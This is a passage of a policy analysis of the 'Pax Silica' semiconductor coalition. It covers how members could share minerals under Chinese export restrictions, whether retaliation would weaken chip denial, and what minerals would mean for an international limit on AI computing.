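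Japan is the harder case, because China has restricted supplies to it for almost all of Pax Silica's existence. China's yttrium exports fell by 26 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. If supplies to every buyer had fallen by the same proportion, Japan would have received about 650 tonnes from China instead of 18. With the 90 tonnes or so that it used to buy elsewhere, its total imports would have fallen by about a quarter instead of 70 per cent.

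Suppose ten members each import 100 tonnes of a mineral a year and China stops supplying one of them. If the other nine each pass on 10 tonnes, all ten have 90. If China then cuts off one of the nine for sharing, the remaining 800 tonnes still give each member 80. Even with five members cut off, all ten would have half their usual supply. China could defeat the arrangement only by cutting off most of the group, which would lose it more sales and give many governments a reason to retaliate together.

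Western governments faced a similar problem in 1973, when Arab oil producers embargoed a few countries, including the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies spread the shortage among importing countries by rerouting tankers. Governments then founded the International Energy Agency. Its members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and they agreed to share oil if one of them loses 7 per cent of its supply.

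Minerals are harder to reroute because a Chinese licence names the end user. A South Korean company that passed its yttrium to a Japanese one could lose its own supply and might be liable under Chinese law. Governments don't own the metal, so they would have to compensate the company or compel it to share.

Members could get around part of this by swapping. A member with a Chinese licence would use Chinese material in its own factories and leave the output of Australian and Malaysian plants to a member that China had refused, so nobody would break a promise to a Chinese supplier. This would work for gallium once Wagerup opens, and to some extent for dysprosium. It wouldn't do much for yttrium before 2028, because so little of it comes from outside China.

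Byrappa and colleagues expect outside pressure to be one of Pax Silica's two main weaknesses. Very few members could break the whole supply chain by leaving, though the paper argues that any of them could. Losing Greece or Costa Rica would have little effect, but the alliance would lose scanners if the Netherlands left, wafers if Japan left, and memory if South Korea left. It therefore needs to protect those few members first, and China is now refusing to supply one of them.

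### Would retaliation make members give up on denying chips?

A coalition that denies chips to China needs fewer countries than Pax Silica has. American, Dutch and Japanese firms make the most important tools, South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the processors.

China's retaliation has already changed American policy, but only in a limited way. Pressure over minerals was enough to reverse the weeks-old controls on chip-design software, but not the older ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

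The US Geological Survey estimates that a year without Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the United States about 0.01 per cent of its GDP. The Netherlands would lose far more, relative to the size of its economy, if it banned all of ASML's sales to China, which exceeded €9 billion in 2024. This comparison leaves out rare earths, whose shortages hurt carmakers much more than gallium shortages do.

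Chipmakers can afford almost any price for yttrium, but retaliation is politically difficult because it hurts other companies. A Dutch or Japanese government would have to explain to its carmakers why their plants had stopped over a rule about lithography machines.

A government's choice can be put roughly like this. Let V be what a successful denial is worth to it, q the chance that the other suppliers keep their restrictions, S the sales that its own firms lose, p the chance of retaliation and L the damage if it comes. The government has reason to stay while

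q × V > S + p × L.

In an invented example, V = 10, S = 3 and L = 4, in billions of dollars, and p = 0.5, so the cost of staying is 5. If each of two other suppliers has a 90 per cent chance of holding firm, q is 0.81 and the benefit is 8.1, so the government stays. If minerals retaliation becomes twice as damaging, the cost rises to 7 and it still stays. But if it comes to think that the United States, one of the two, has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its own restrictions, q falls to 0.36, the benefit falls to 3.6, and the government leaves even though China has done nothing new.

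There is real doubt about American resolve. Washington allows H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of their value, while it asks partners to coordinate their export controls. Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." American controls have also restricted allies. In June 2026 an American directive required the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended, Brookings reports. In December the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, named both the United States and China as countries that had restricted access to advanced technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

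A coalition could reduce the damage from retaliation with stockpiles and price guarantees, which are cheap for minerals bought in such small amounts. It has no similar remedy if a leading member sells what it asks the others to withhold.

### What would minerals add to a limit on AI?

Pax Silica isn't trying to limit AI. At the June summit, Helberg said that the future would belong to "who builds first and builds the most capacity". WAICO promotes safety, but its founders haven't announced any limit on computing power either.

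A limit that left China out would be hard to sustain whatever happened to its mineral exports. Brookings describes some Chinese models as near the frontier, and their developers let anyone download and adapt them. China also makes its own AI chips, and one forecast expected rented data centres abroad and smuggled chips to supply only about two-fifths of its advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If American and European laboratories stopped at an agreed limit, Chinese ones could pass them within a year or two. The members would then have to give up the limit or find a way to stop China.

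The research on such agreements pays little attention to minerals. Scher and Thiergart examine how to verify a limit on training, and Barnett and Scher compare a halt with a national race. Both base their arguments on chips, data centres and chip factories. The critics of Pax Silica discuss minerals but not limits on AI. Any link between the two subjects is therefore an inference, and it seems weak given the quantities involved.

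Inspectors couldn't count chips by tracking minerals. If each wafer takes roughly 40 grams of yttrium oxide and yields 30 accelerators, making 100,000 accelerators would use about 130 kilograms. China exports around 100 tonnes of yttrium a month. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the yttrium for a very large AI system would fit on a pallet or two and go unnoticed in trade statistics. Scanners are much easier to track because ASML makes only a few hundred a year.

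A halt would also weaken China's mineral leverage over AI. AI needs the minerals mostly for making new chips, and a coalition that had stopped building larger systems would need fewer chips. China could still threaten carmakers and jet-engine makers.

Minerals give China a better bargaining position. It could demand more for joining, such as relief from chip controls, and punish governments that tried to impose a limit on it from outside. If China joined, it and the United States could jointly refuse chips, tools and minerals to a country that broke the rules, though nearly all the pressure would come from withholding chips and tools.

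### Four relations with China

| Relation | What it means | Nearest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | China accepts the same rules and checks as everyone else | None |
| Party to a separate bargain | China trades specific concessions with the coalition or its leading member | The US–China truce |
| Tolerated outsider | Members trade with China, and may join its groups, while they build up other suppliers | Kazakhstan's policy |
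| Opponent | Members cut China off from key technology and stay out of its groups | The draft American letter |

Barnett and Scher make the strongest case for full membership. The halt they favour has to cover every country able to build advanced AI, so a coalition can't achieve it without China. China's foreign ministry also asks for inclusion. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, as paraphrased in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But she didn't offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, which a halt would require, and American officials haven't offered to let them into American ones.

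Admitting China to the coalition wouldn't guarantee the other members access to its minerals. China belonged to the World Trade Organization when it limited rare-earth exports with quotas. The United States, the European Union and Japan brought a case in 2012 and won it in 2014, and the quotas ended in 2015. A factory with a few months' stock can't wait three years for export limits to end. Trade rules also contain a security exception, and China now justifies its export licensing on security grounds. Chinese membership would make no sense in a coalition meant to reduce dependence on China or deny it chips.

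A separate bargain needs much less trust. If Beijing needs to stop controls from escalating, as the Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues, it has a reason to keep a deal. The truce supports this, because it survived the November rule on rented chips. Washington and Beijing have also begun to bargain over AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that they would work out ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency notification system in September, but it wasn't yet operating, VOA reports.

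Washington negotiates with Beijing mainly for itself, and the truce did nothing about China's ban on sales to Japan. If this continues, the coalition members most exposed to China will have reason to make their own deals with Beijing. A bargain would hold a coalition together better if the United States refused to extend it unless it also covered Japan, though Washington would have to make concessions in return. The bargains have also been brief, and a two-month extension is too short to justify investing in a factory. An agreement to report AI accidents is useful but doesn't limit anyone's computing power.

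Writers who worry about depending on both the United States and China argue for coexisting with China while keeping it outside the coalition. Brookings recommends that Japan, South Korea, European countries and others work with Pax Silica on supply chains and build joint capacity alongside it, including shared stocks of accelerators. It accepts that many of them will keep using cheap Chinese AI models. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small groups in which each country holds something the others need, so that none can coerce the rest. Liu notes that China also depends on other countries, since Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon it uses.

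This is closest to what most members already do. Akbaruddin told Business Standard that moving India's dependence from China to the United States is "not an Indian goal". But mutual need hasn't protected Japan, whose firms supply Chinese chip factories with wafers and chemicals. Such dependence deters China only if the supplier is prepared to stop selling, and Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure. Liu mentions rare earths only in a list of inputs, and Brookings largely leaves minerals to Pax Silica. Neither explains what a member should do when its mineral licences stop.

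Three arguments support treating China as an opponent. An unnamed American official told Reuters that a country can't credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a rival system designed by China. Byrappa and colleagues argue that a secure supply chain requires control of every stage, and that the gap in refining could threaten all the other stages. Scher and Thiergart make an AI safety argument, that export controls leave fewer governments to bring into an agreement.

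A coalition does not need to control every stage of production. China makes most of the world's silicon metal but has no hold on chipmakers, and other countries could replace most of the older chips they buy from China. Refining is a real gap, but it affects only a few materials and will probably narrow from 2028. An open break with China before then would spread Japan's shortage of yttrium and heavy rare earths to other members. It could also defeat the safety argument for the coalition if China responded by making more chips where inspectors could not see them.

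The coalition's members don't seem ready to do without China. Washington is still selling H200s to China, and in November, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the ten governments closest to the initiative signed a text that does not name China.
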